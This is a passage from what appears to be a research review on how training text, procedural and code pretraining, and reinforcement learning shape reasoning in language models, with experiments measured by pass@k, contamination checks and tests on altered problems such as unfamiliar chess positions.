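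To test the idea, the researchers generated ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a small transformer on a million samples from each. Each sample showed only a small neighbourhood of the network, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. The models estimated the relationships within these pairs much more accurately when they wrote out other variables first. The models chose these intermediate variables themselves, and 70% of the time the chosen variables accounted for all the influence that one variable in the pair had on the other.

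The benefit of writing steps depended on the training text. When the researchers drew the neighbourhoods from a different network, so that variables appeared together without influencing each other, the models had no reliable relationships to connect step by step. When each sample showed nearly every variable, writing steps made little difference. A model trained on full samples, which included the test pairs, needed over three times as much training to predict those pairs without steps as well as a model trained on local samples did with them.

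This is a very pure form of recombination, since the model builds a new chain from links in its training text. But each link is a fixed fact about two named variables, whereas the slope formula works for any numbers. Prystawski and colleagues leave such abstract knowledge to future work.

### De Bruijn structure

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole written solutions. A set of solutions has de Bruijn structure if the last c tokens determine which tokens can come next. Each solution is then a path through a graph that has a node for every possible stretch of c tokens and an arrow for every valid way to add a token. A model that has learned all the arrows can follow paths that were not in its training text.

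Suppose each statement is a single token, one document contains A followed by B, and another contains B followed by C. If c = 1, a model that starts from A writes B, then writes C based on B alone. The path A–B–C is new, although each of its steps appears in one of the documents. If c = 2, the model has to predict what follows the pair AB, which neither document contains. Real sentences can differ in the same way. "Paris has an oceanic climate" makes sense after any sentence, whereas "It has an oceanic climate" depends on what came before.

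When c is small, a model can learn many solutions from relatively few examples. If a problem has ten stages with ten possible statements at each, and any statement can follow any statement from the stage before, there are 10¹⁰ paths but only 9 × 100 = 900 arrows. Nadgir and colleagues proved that in a graph with |E| arrows, it takes on average at most |E|/ε randomly drawn solutions before a fraction 1 − ε of all paths contain only arrows that have already appeared. Covering 95% of the ten billion paths therefore takes at most 900/0.05 = 18,000 solutions on average. They also proved that in some of these graphs, short solutions contain every arrow that the longest ones use, which would explain how a model can solve longer problems than it trained on.

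Small transformers trained on artificial graphs behaved much as the theory predicts. The number of samples they needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows, and some learned over 95% of the paths from as little as a hundred-billionth of them. The researchers then disguised the structure by swapping symbols according to their position in the solution. The underlying graph was unchanged, but the models needed as many samples as the larger, disguised graph would require. They had learned the transitions as written without discovering the simpler rule behind them, which counts against the idea that models derive their reasoning from first principles, at least in models of this size.

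### Writing down where a solution stands

A worked example can give a problem de Bruijn structure by stating the intermediate results. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 50,000 equations. Some solutions listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Others also gave the new equation after each operation, so the model could continue from there and ignore everything earlier. Accuracy was 97.3% with the intermediate equations and 58.7% without them. A model trained to answer with no steps scored 56.4%.

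The list of operations, though close to a set of instructions, hardly helped. Of this version's correct answers, 16.6% followed from incorrect steps, which suggests that the model was often guessing the answer from the look of the problem. That made errors in its steps less harmful. When the researchers inserted random operations with a probability of 30% at each step, it still solved 428 test problems, compared with 190 for the version that wrote out every equation and carried its mistakes forward.

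Longer solutions do not account for the gain. In a second task, models answered questions about who knew where an object was in a story. Models that wrote down everyone's beliefs after each event scored 86.6%, while a control that retold the story and described each change, in text of roughly similar length, scored 43.8%.

The researchers also looked for the same structure in the solutions of larger models. They tested Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, letting it see only the question and its 70 most recent tokens as it worked. It kept about 75% of its usual accuracy, though correct solutions typically ran to around a thousand tokens. When it saw 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it solved none of the problems. On graduate-level science questions, it needed 900 recent tokens to keep the same share of its accuracy. Much of this model's written reasoning is evidently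 local, but it is still unknown whether local training text caused this, because nobody varied the training text.

### Practice without content

Some training text contains procedures and almost nothing else. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on the output of simple algorithms before showing them any ordinary text. One kind of output was a string of random symbols followed by the same string with duplicates removed. Others were sorted lists, balanced brackets, or successive states of a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. The models saw only these worked examples, never the algorithms or any description of them.

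The researchers first tested very small transformers on simple skills. When asked to recall one of 30 stored values, a model with no warm-up was 10% accurate, while one that had first trained on brackets was 98% accurate. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the warm-up sequences, so it depended on the order of the symbols and not just on extra training. The skills were also fairly specific. Practising removing duplicates raised accuracy at sorting from 82.7% to 93.5%, but lowered accuracy at adding numbers written backwards from 76.4% to 44.6%.

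In larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, a warm-up on about 2 million tokens of this material, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the text that followed, improved prediction of English, code and mathematics. With a suitable warm-up, models needed only 55% of the English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the usual loss. One model with 124 million parameters also solved some short programming problems, while an otherwise identical model without the warm-up solved none in 80 attempts.

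The effect is less dependable in tiny models. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) tried the same kinds of sequence on models with 0.69 million parameters. On three of four collections of text and code, the models did no better than with no pretraining. The test was not an exact repetition, because it used much more abstract data relative to the later training. The researchers then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrite the program that generates the sequences, and kept each rewrite that improved later learning. The resulting sequences beat those from hand-written programs on all four collections and helped with four kinds of puzzle. Their lead on text and code shrank with further ordinary training, from 0.78–1.55 points of perplexity (a measure of prediction error) after 2,000 steps to 0.06–0.14 after 20,000.

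So the main benefit seems to be speed. Still, a model can learn part of what it needs to handle information, such as how to track what is nested inside what, from text with no facts about the world.

### Code in pretraining

Developers suspected that training on code improves reasoning in general, but no one tested this properly until much later. Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of English and code. In one set of runs, they replaced some of the English with code, and in another they added code to a fixed amount of English. Any harm in the second set cannot come from a shortage of English.

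Code helped when the answer had a formal structure, as in translating English sentences into logical notation, including sentences whose structure was new to the model. On that task, the trend lines implied a gain of about 15 percentage points between no code and all code. The models were no better at balancing brackets, so the improvement came from getting the relations between words right. Code also helped with arithmetic, especially on long numbers, though in the runs where it replaced English the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code. In both sets of runs, however, code made the models worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones, at general knowledge and at understanding what a speaker implies.

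In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. One smaller model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly ordinary text. It scored a relative 8.8% higher on language reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 54%. The tests included sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to, so "reasoning" is used broadly here. On factual knowledge, a model that began with equal parts code and text did 21% better than the one that began with code alone.

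The quality of the code also mattered. Python problems with formally verified solutions improved language reasoning by 9% compared with code collected from the web. Both studies support including some code in pretraining, though using too much in place of other text has real drawbacks.

### How much text a procedure needs

The amount of relevant training text can determine whether a model learns a procedure or a shortcut. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked models as they learned to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The procedure is to recall both areas and compare them. One shortcut is to pick the country mentioned more often in the training text, which works fairly well because large countries get more mentions. Another is to always pick the country named first, or always the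 one named second.

The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of natural text mixed with sentences that stated which of two countries was larger. These sentences gave the answer without the reasoning behind it. At many points during training, the researchers checked which of the three strategies best predicted the models' choices.

Every model began by favouring the more frequently mentioned country. When comparison sentences made up none of the text, or only 0.01% of it, the models then switched to favouring a position and continued to do so. At 0.1%, they went through the same two stages, then began to use the real areas after about 2,500 training steps. At 1%, they skipped the position stage and began to use the areas within the first 1,000 steps.

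How evenly the text covers the countries also made a difference. The researchers' natural text came from a collection that mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When they selected documents and wrote comparison sentences so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for familiar names nearly vanished and the models learned the comparison sooner. (Choosing different documents also changes their subject matter, which may account for part of the effect.)

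The small models may have memorised some comparisons. A 0.1% share is 1.1 million tokens, or about 55,000 sentences of 20 tokens, which is more than twice the 23,005 pairs that 215 countries and territories can form. Chan and colleagues recognise the risk and ran a further check with 20% of the pairs held out. The Olmo 2 models are more informative on this point because they trained on natural text without the added sentences. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion-parameter model began to do so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Across nine kinds of comparison, shortcuts generally came before the correct method, though some stages were missing. Nobody altered the training text of these larger models, so only the small ones provide evidence that text causes the stages.

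This makes it harder to choose between retrieval and recombination as explanations, because the same model can rely on a shortcut early in training and a procedure later. The text that teaches the procedure may also have no visible effect until there is enough of it.

### Procedures supplied at answer time

Researchers can also give a model text when it answers, without changing its weights. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) describes a store of 32 million short procedures built from about three million written solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. A language model split each solution into smaller questions and wrote a general procedure for each question. The procedures averaged about 200 tokens and left out the particular calculations.

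When a model starts a new problem, a prompt inserted into its chain of thought leads it to describe a simpler problem that might help. The system searches the store for similar questions and adds a matching procedure to the chain of thought. It makes separate attempts with different procedures and favours the shorter attempts, on the theory that a model writes more when it is unsure.

The researchers tested three models on six sets of problems. The table gives the average accuracy with eight attempts per problem.

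| Text supplied to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Passages from a large document collection | 43.7% |
| Google results | 51.1% |
| Openings of solutions to similar problems | 44.4% |
| Summary of a solution to a similar problem | 45.1% |
| General templates, from two small libraries | 46.3% and 46.8% |
| None, but favouring shorter attempts | 53.3% |
| Procedures from the store, favouring shorter attempts | 58.0% |

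The fairest comparison is between the last two rows. With 30 attempts, the corresponding figures were 54.9% and 59.8%, so sampling and selection alone produced about half of the total improvement over 50.0%. The poor result for the openings of solutions is only weak evidence against worked examples, because the system supplied just the first 256 tokens of each solution and could easily have cut off the useful part.

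These results fit recombination well. The models took a procedure written for one problem and used it on another, and they did better when someone found the procedure for them. Kambhampati argued that language models have relevant knowledge but struggle to assemble it. Choosing which piece of knowledge to use next seems to be part of the difficulty here.

But a hint also helps a person who could have worked out the method alone, so the gain does not rule out that the models can derive methods themselves. It is also unclear whether the store supplies knowledge that the models lack or helps them retrieve what is already in their weights. Wu and colleagues did not determine which entries produced the gains. The store also covers the same subjects as the tests, and although the makers of the source collection removed test problems, similar ones may remain. A cleaner experiment would supply the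 procedure to a model whose training text is known to lack it, like the model without linear algebra that Byrnes imagines.

### Instructions, worked examples or code?

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuning study, comes closest to comparing the three forms directly. The researchers took coding questions with answers in ten programming languages and rewrote the answers. They turned some into pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in plain English. In others, they kept the code but removed the spacing, replaced the names or added absurd comments. Over 3,331 experiments, they fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on language, mathematics and programming.

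Damaging the structure of the code hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, particularly in mathematics and programming. Pseudocode and flowcharts, which a computer cannot run, could be as effective as real code. Code with misleading content also remained competitive as long as it still looked regular. The benefit seems to come from the orderly layout of a procedure, and whether the procedure runs makes little difference. However, these models had already been pretrained, so flowcharts may have worked by drawing on code the models had seen before.

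The choice of code matters too. In 83% of the experiments in *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), fine-tuning on code within a suitable range of length or complexity improved reasoning more than fine-tuning on a varied mixture. The true advantage may be smaller, because when several ranges are tried, one can beat the mixture by chance. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their store helped more when its procedures came only from programming solutions than when they came only from mathematics, even on mathematics problems.

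Worked examples that show the intermediate results have the most support as training text for teaching a model a procedure. They produced the largest gain in the equation experiment, and deleting them reduced performance the most in *MathaMAGICal*, although the test's layout may explain that drop. Code is a useful supplement. General instructions have the least support as training text, partly because few experiments isolate them, but they work well in prompts for models that can already follow them. No one has yet compared the three by training models from scratch on equal amounts of each.

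Worked examples can also teach a rule that the text never states. The models trained on sorted lists and balanced brackets had no description of sorting or nesting in their training text.

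## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning beyond pretraining

RL rewards a correct result however the model reached it, so in principle it could reinforce a method that no document contains. This has happened in Go, where programs that learned only by playing against themselves found their own strategies and surpassed the best human players. If RL does the same for language models, the contents of the training text matter much less.

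Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why RL may work differently for language models than for Go programs. A Go program can start from random moves, but a language model that started from random tokens would almost never write a correct solution. Developers therefore begin RL with a pretrained model, whose attempts already resemble human solutions. Starting there also makes it hard for the model to move far from its pretraining text, because most departures are nonsense and earn no reward.

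### One round of training

In a common RL algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several attempts at one problem, say eight. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely, and it limits the size of each update. The next round starts from the slightly changed model.

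If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is common with hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight. RL can reinforce an unusual method only after the model has produced it by chance.

### Measuring what a model can solve

To find out whether RL has given a model a new ability, researchers compare it with the model it started from. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then a fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) of all possible sets of k attempts contains no correct one. Therefore

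pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 1 correct answer in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. There are 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and 126 of them leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Researchers then average each score over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of its attempts and never solves another, and RL raises the 2% to 60%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%. But pass@256 stays at about 50%, because the base model was already almost certain to solve the easier problem at least once in 256 attempts. RL has made the model more reliable at something it could already do, which researchers call sharpening. If RL had taught the model to solve the other problem, pass@256 would have risen too.

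When k is large, a model can succeed on this measure by guessing. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

### Evidence that RL only sharpens

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and image questions. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On every mathematics test, the RL-trained version did better with one attempt, but the base model did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts.

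The researchers also ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with 2,000 competition-level problems for training and 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
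| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy with one attempt improved mostly early in training, while accuracy with 256 attempts fell mostly later. After 150 steps, pass@256 on the test problems was within a point of the base model's. Five other RL algorithms gave similar figures, from 67.0% to 69.7%. The best-supported finding is therefore that RL barely changed the range of problems the model could solve, and that the shrinkage depends on how long training continues. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the same pattern. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

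Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to how training treats solutions that the base model rarely finds. These seldom appear in a small group of attempts, so training does not reinforce them, and they can disappear as the model changes. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on the problems at risk, which preserved these solutions and also gave better single-attempt accuracy than ordinary GRPO. The shrinkage therefore looks like a fault in the training recipe that developers can fix.

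The lists of solved problems also point to sharpening. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems, and the RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Guessing does not seem to explain the base model's results. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that it could guess without reasoning, then read its chains of thought for the hardest ones it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one chain of thought was valid. In one case, the base model calculated a negative number of people, wrote that there must be an error, and eventually reached the correct answer, 73. The base model therefore already had the habit of checking and retrying that people often credit to RL.

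Unlike RL, fine-tuning on text from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. After developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, it stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had.

### Learning to combine skills

RL can hardly teach a skill that a model already has, so *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that no model could have seen before. The task uses 25 functions that change strings of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn to "hello" gives "helo" and then "oleh".

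The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on single-function problems until it learned what each function does. They then trained it with RL that rewarded only a correct final string. RL on single functions raised accuracy on those problems to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on longer chains. RL that included pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. The test chains used functions that were left out of the RL problems. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to pairs, accuracy on chains of three never exceeded 2.6%.

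On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the RL-trained model as the number of attempts grew, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. On chains of five functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. A test that mixes easy and hard problems can hide such a gain.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. RL on strings alone raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basic steps of Countdown, but a model that hadn't learned them failed completely.

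RL's contribution here may be modest. Llama's pretraining text includes a lot of computer code, which is full of nested functions. Fine-tuning on single functions may have trained the model to apply only one, since it ignored the chain in more than half of the three-function problems. Part of RL's effect could have been to undo that habit. Either way, the model is recombining functions it had already learned.

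Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, come closer to showing that RL can produce a new method. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen. During RL, the model first became more reliable at single replacements. It then began to merge several replacements into one valid step, and reused these compressed steps on problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. The researchers repeated the main test with an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely found them in 1,024. The compressed steps are new procedures, although each one replaces a sequence of old steps.

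Other experiments show that the results of RL depend heavily on the practice problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after RL, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. They also stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on separate operations also did not transfer reliably to combined tasks. Both results agree with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single functions failed. Practice on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked mathematics problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became part of the next. Accuracy on linked triples was 69% after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, in a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% compared with 58%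 in a 30-billion-parameter one.

Researchers disagree about whether RL can start this process or only extend it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five calculations helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that RL maintained the ability to combine steps but did not deepen it. Some of the conflict may be due to difficulty, since Yuan and colleagues used RL on pairs that their model could sometimes solve, while chains of three to five may have been too hard to earn a reward.

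### Gains where the starting model is weak

RL can also widen the range of solvable problems in less artificial tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal statements of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, the RL-trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. Its success rate with 8 attempts (88.2%) was higher than the starting model's with 256 (85.7%). At equal numbers of attempts, the gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might eventually solve some of the 33. *KARL* (2026), which describes a search system, similarly reports that the RL-trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish the base model's limit, though, since Yue and colleagues'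 base models often needed far more to catch up.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, explain why longer training sometimes widens the range of problems a model can solve and sometimes narrows it. Training on hard problems adds the most new ability, but prolonged training on them makes the model forget how to solve easier ones. In mathematics, the model has so much to forget that pass@k can fall even while it learns to solve some new problems. The gains are easier to see in an unfamiliar subject, where it has little to forget. The researchers saw the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, which they pretrained with some digits much rarer than others. RL on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network got worse at the common ones.

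### The edge of competence

The conflicting studies mostly used models whose pretraining text the researchers did not control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all the text their models were trained on. A program drew a graph of quantities, with links showing which quantities depend on which others, then filled in numbers and turned the graph into a word problem about zoos, schools or film festivals. For example, part of a problem might state that a city has 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools, for a total of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The number of arithmetic operations in the whole graph sets the problem's difficulty, and the same graph can produce a problem about schools or about animals.

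The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses. After pretraining, with 128 attempts per problem, the models solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20.

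RL then trained the models on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. With every range, pass@1 rose on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but pass@128 did not. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by as much as 42 points, with gains even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any the models had trained on. Rewards soon levelled off in training on problems with 7 to 10 operations, which were too easy, or 17 to 20, which were too hard. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but solves at least once in many.

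The gain from RL also depended on how much difficult material was in pretraining. RL added the most, over 22 points of pass@128 on the hardest problems, when a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the 2-to-10 range. When the share was larger, the base model was already better and RL added less.

Another experiment varied the share of school problems in the pretraining text. These had only 2 operations, while the rest of the text was zoo problems with 2 to 20. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations. RL failed to teach the models to solve school problems when these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points. The models had to apply what they had learned about long solutions from the zoo problems. On easier school problems they mostly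 reused structures from the zoo problems, but on harder ones more of the correct solutions had new structures.

The 1% figure is not a general threshold. In another run, 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered the full range of difficulty, and there was considerable transfer even when RL included no school problems. Even 1% of this training text is a large amount, 100 million tokens. At 0%, the model had never read a sentence about schools. Its failure shows that RL cannot easily make up for an entirely unfamiliar setting, but it is weak evidence about whether RL can teach new methods in familiar settings.

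These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that reinforcement learning sharpened abilities the model already had. Yuan and colleagues found new ability when they tested long chains of unfamiliar functions, with practice problems just within the model's reach. The explanation is not quite complete, because Qwen2.5-7B failed to solve about a third of Yue and colleagues' training problems in 256 attempts, so it had plenty of room to improve. Most of those problems were probably too hard to earn a reward in groups of eight attempts, and practice on easier ones did not help the model enough to solve them.

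### Reasoning practice before RL

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL. The model still learns to predict text, but from a narrower selection that is closer to the tasks RL will use. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between this stage and RL, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for most of the mid-training. Using 80% of the computation for mid-training and 20% for RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on that range. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split was best. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems. With more total computation, however, RL alone gave the highest pass@128 on them.

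In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) tried a version of mid-training on ordinary text. They had another language model insert "thoughts" into passages of pretraining text, filling in reasoning the writer had left out. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict half of this text in the usual way. For the other half, it read the start of a passage, then wrote a thought and a continuation. A judge model compared the continuation with the original and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

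After further RL on mathematics problems, the model averaged 38% on five tests of mathematics and science. A model that went straight from pretraining to RL averaged 12%, and mid-training on the raw text gave less than half of the full method's result. Part of this large improvement may come from the inserted thoughts, just as models benefit from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. An average also cannot show whether the model now solves problems it previously could not solve. Still, the result suggests that how well RL works depends heavily on whether the model has already read worked reasoning.

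### How far this applies to frontier models

Outsiders do not know what text the developers of frontier models used for training or which problems they chose for RL. Outsiders usually cannot sample from the base model either, so they cannot compare pass@k before and after RL.

The numbers from Zhang and colleagues' models should not be applied to frontier models, because Zhang's models had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and were trained only on word problems. A frontier model's training text covers schools, zoos and almost everything else, so it is more likely to lack a technique than a setting. Nobody has measured how often a technique must appear in ordinary text before RL can build on it.

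The mechanism is more likely to carry over to larger models, because a model of any size learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers, which raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on the hardest problems in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Practice on combined problems also helped a 30-billion-parameter model, though that is still small by frontier standards.

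The edge of competence also moves as a model improves. Once a model can solve problems with 14 operations, it may be able to learn to solve some with 18, and Zhang and colleagues recommend updating the practice problems accordingly. Repeated RL may therefore take a model beyond the limits of its base model. Frontier developers can afford many more rounds than academic groups can, and their RL-trained models have since produced new mathematical proofs. But this approach needs checkable problems at every level of difficulty along the way, which are hard to provide if checking an answer takes a laboratory experiment.

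## Tests that change familiar problems and plans

Outsiders cannot read the training text of frontier models, but they can change a problem and see whether a model still solves it. The change should keep the problem's structure and remove whatever would help the model recall the answer. In the slope exercise, a researcher might choose new points, rename the axes, or redefine slope as the change in x divided by the change in y. A stored answer would not help with any of these versions. A model that knows the formula should manage the new points, but it might not recognise the problem under new names, and it would have to invert the formula for the new definition. The result is the drop in accuracy from the original problems to the changed ones.

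### Why a high score is not enough

Such tests are needed because of contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training text. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better on the 2025 one. One possible explanation is that the models' training text included the 2024 problems and their solutions.

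In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. Because a web page may not be in a model's training data, they also deleted a wrong answer from each question and asked models to restore it. GPT-4o reproduced the missing text word for word 15.6% of the time. Some of this is probably recall, but the figure overstates it because a model can guess some wrong answers from the remaining ones.

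They also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that they referred to the key people and things indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This is weak evidence of memorisation. The rewriting may have made some questions harder, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, close to guessing, which suggests a fault in the scoring. (Training a model only on text from before a chosen date is another way to rule out contamination.)

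A drop can also have causes other than lost recall. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, measured how sensitive eight open code models were to small changes in their input. They interpret high sensitivity as a sign that the model either memorised the original or lacks the knowledge needed for the changed version. The new notation may also be harder to read, the model may run out of space for its answer, or the grader may reject a good answer. All of these problems come up in the studies below. The opposite error is possible too, because a model may recognise the original problem despite the changes, which makes a small drop weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems.

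### Early results

In 2022, researchers found that an early open model did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in its training text. Nobody outside the companies that build current frontier models can count how often each number appears in those models' training text, so the test described below uses chess positions instead. Current models still do much better on common positions than on rare ones.

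Other researchers kept a familiar task and changed one of its rules. In base 9, for example, 7 + 5 is written 13, and a model that had learned addition mostly in base 10 tended to get such sums wrong. Dong Zhang (2026) applied the same idea to the laws of physics in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Current models pass some of these tests and fail others.

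GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, varied the names and numbers in GSM8K's school word problems. One version also added a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. According to Zhang, this lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. But an irrelevant statement mostly tests whether a model is easily distracted, since a model could know the right procedure and still wrongly assume that every number in the problem matters. Frontier models now solve nearly all of the original GSM8K problems, but those scores are little evidence of how easily the models are distracted. Renamed planning problems better show how current models handle unfamiliar wording.

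### Chess positions from familiar to random

Chess databases record how often each position has occurred in serious play, so researchers can estimate how familiar a position is to a language model without seeing any training text. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The researchers created less familiar ones by making ten random legal moves for each side from the usual starting position and discarding any result that was in the database. They created the least familiar ones by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board, which gives positions that look nothing like a real game but still follow the rules.

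Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to recommend one move and justify it in at most three sentences. A chess engine then calculated how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. A loss of 300 is roughly the value of a knight or a bishop. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum.

| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Random pieces |
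|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |

(Four of the GPT-5 figures are worked out from the overall average and the percentage changes that Pleiss and colleagues give.)

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar, and much of the decline came from illegal moves. Gemini's illegal-move rate rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% in random ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. In one random position where White was in check, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed an illegal knight move that did not address the check. With moderate reasoning, it identified the check but chose a legal move that gave up a winning position.

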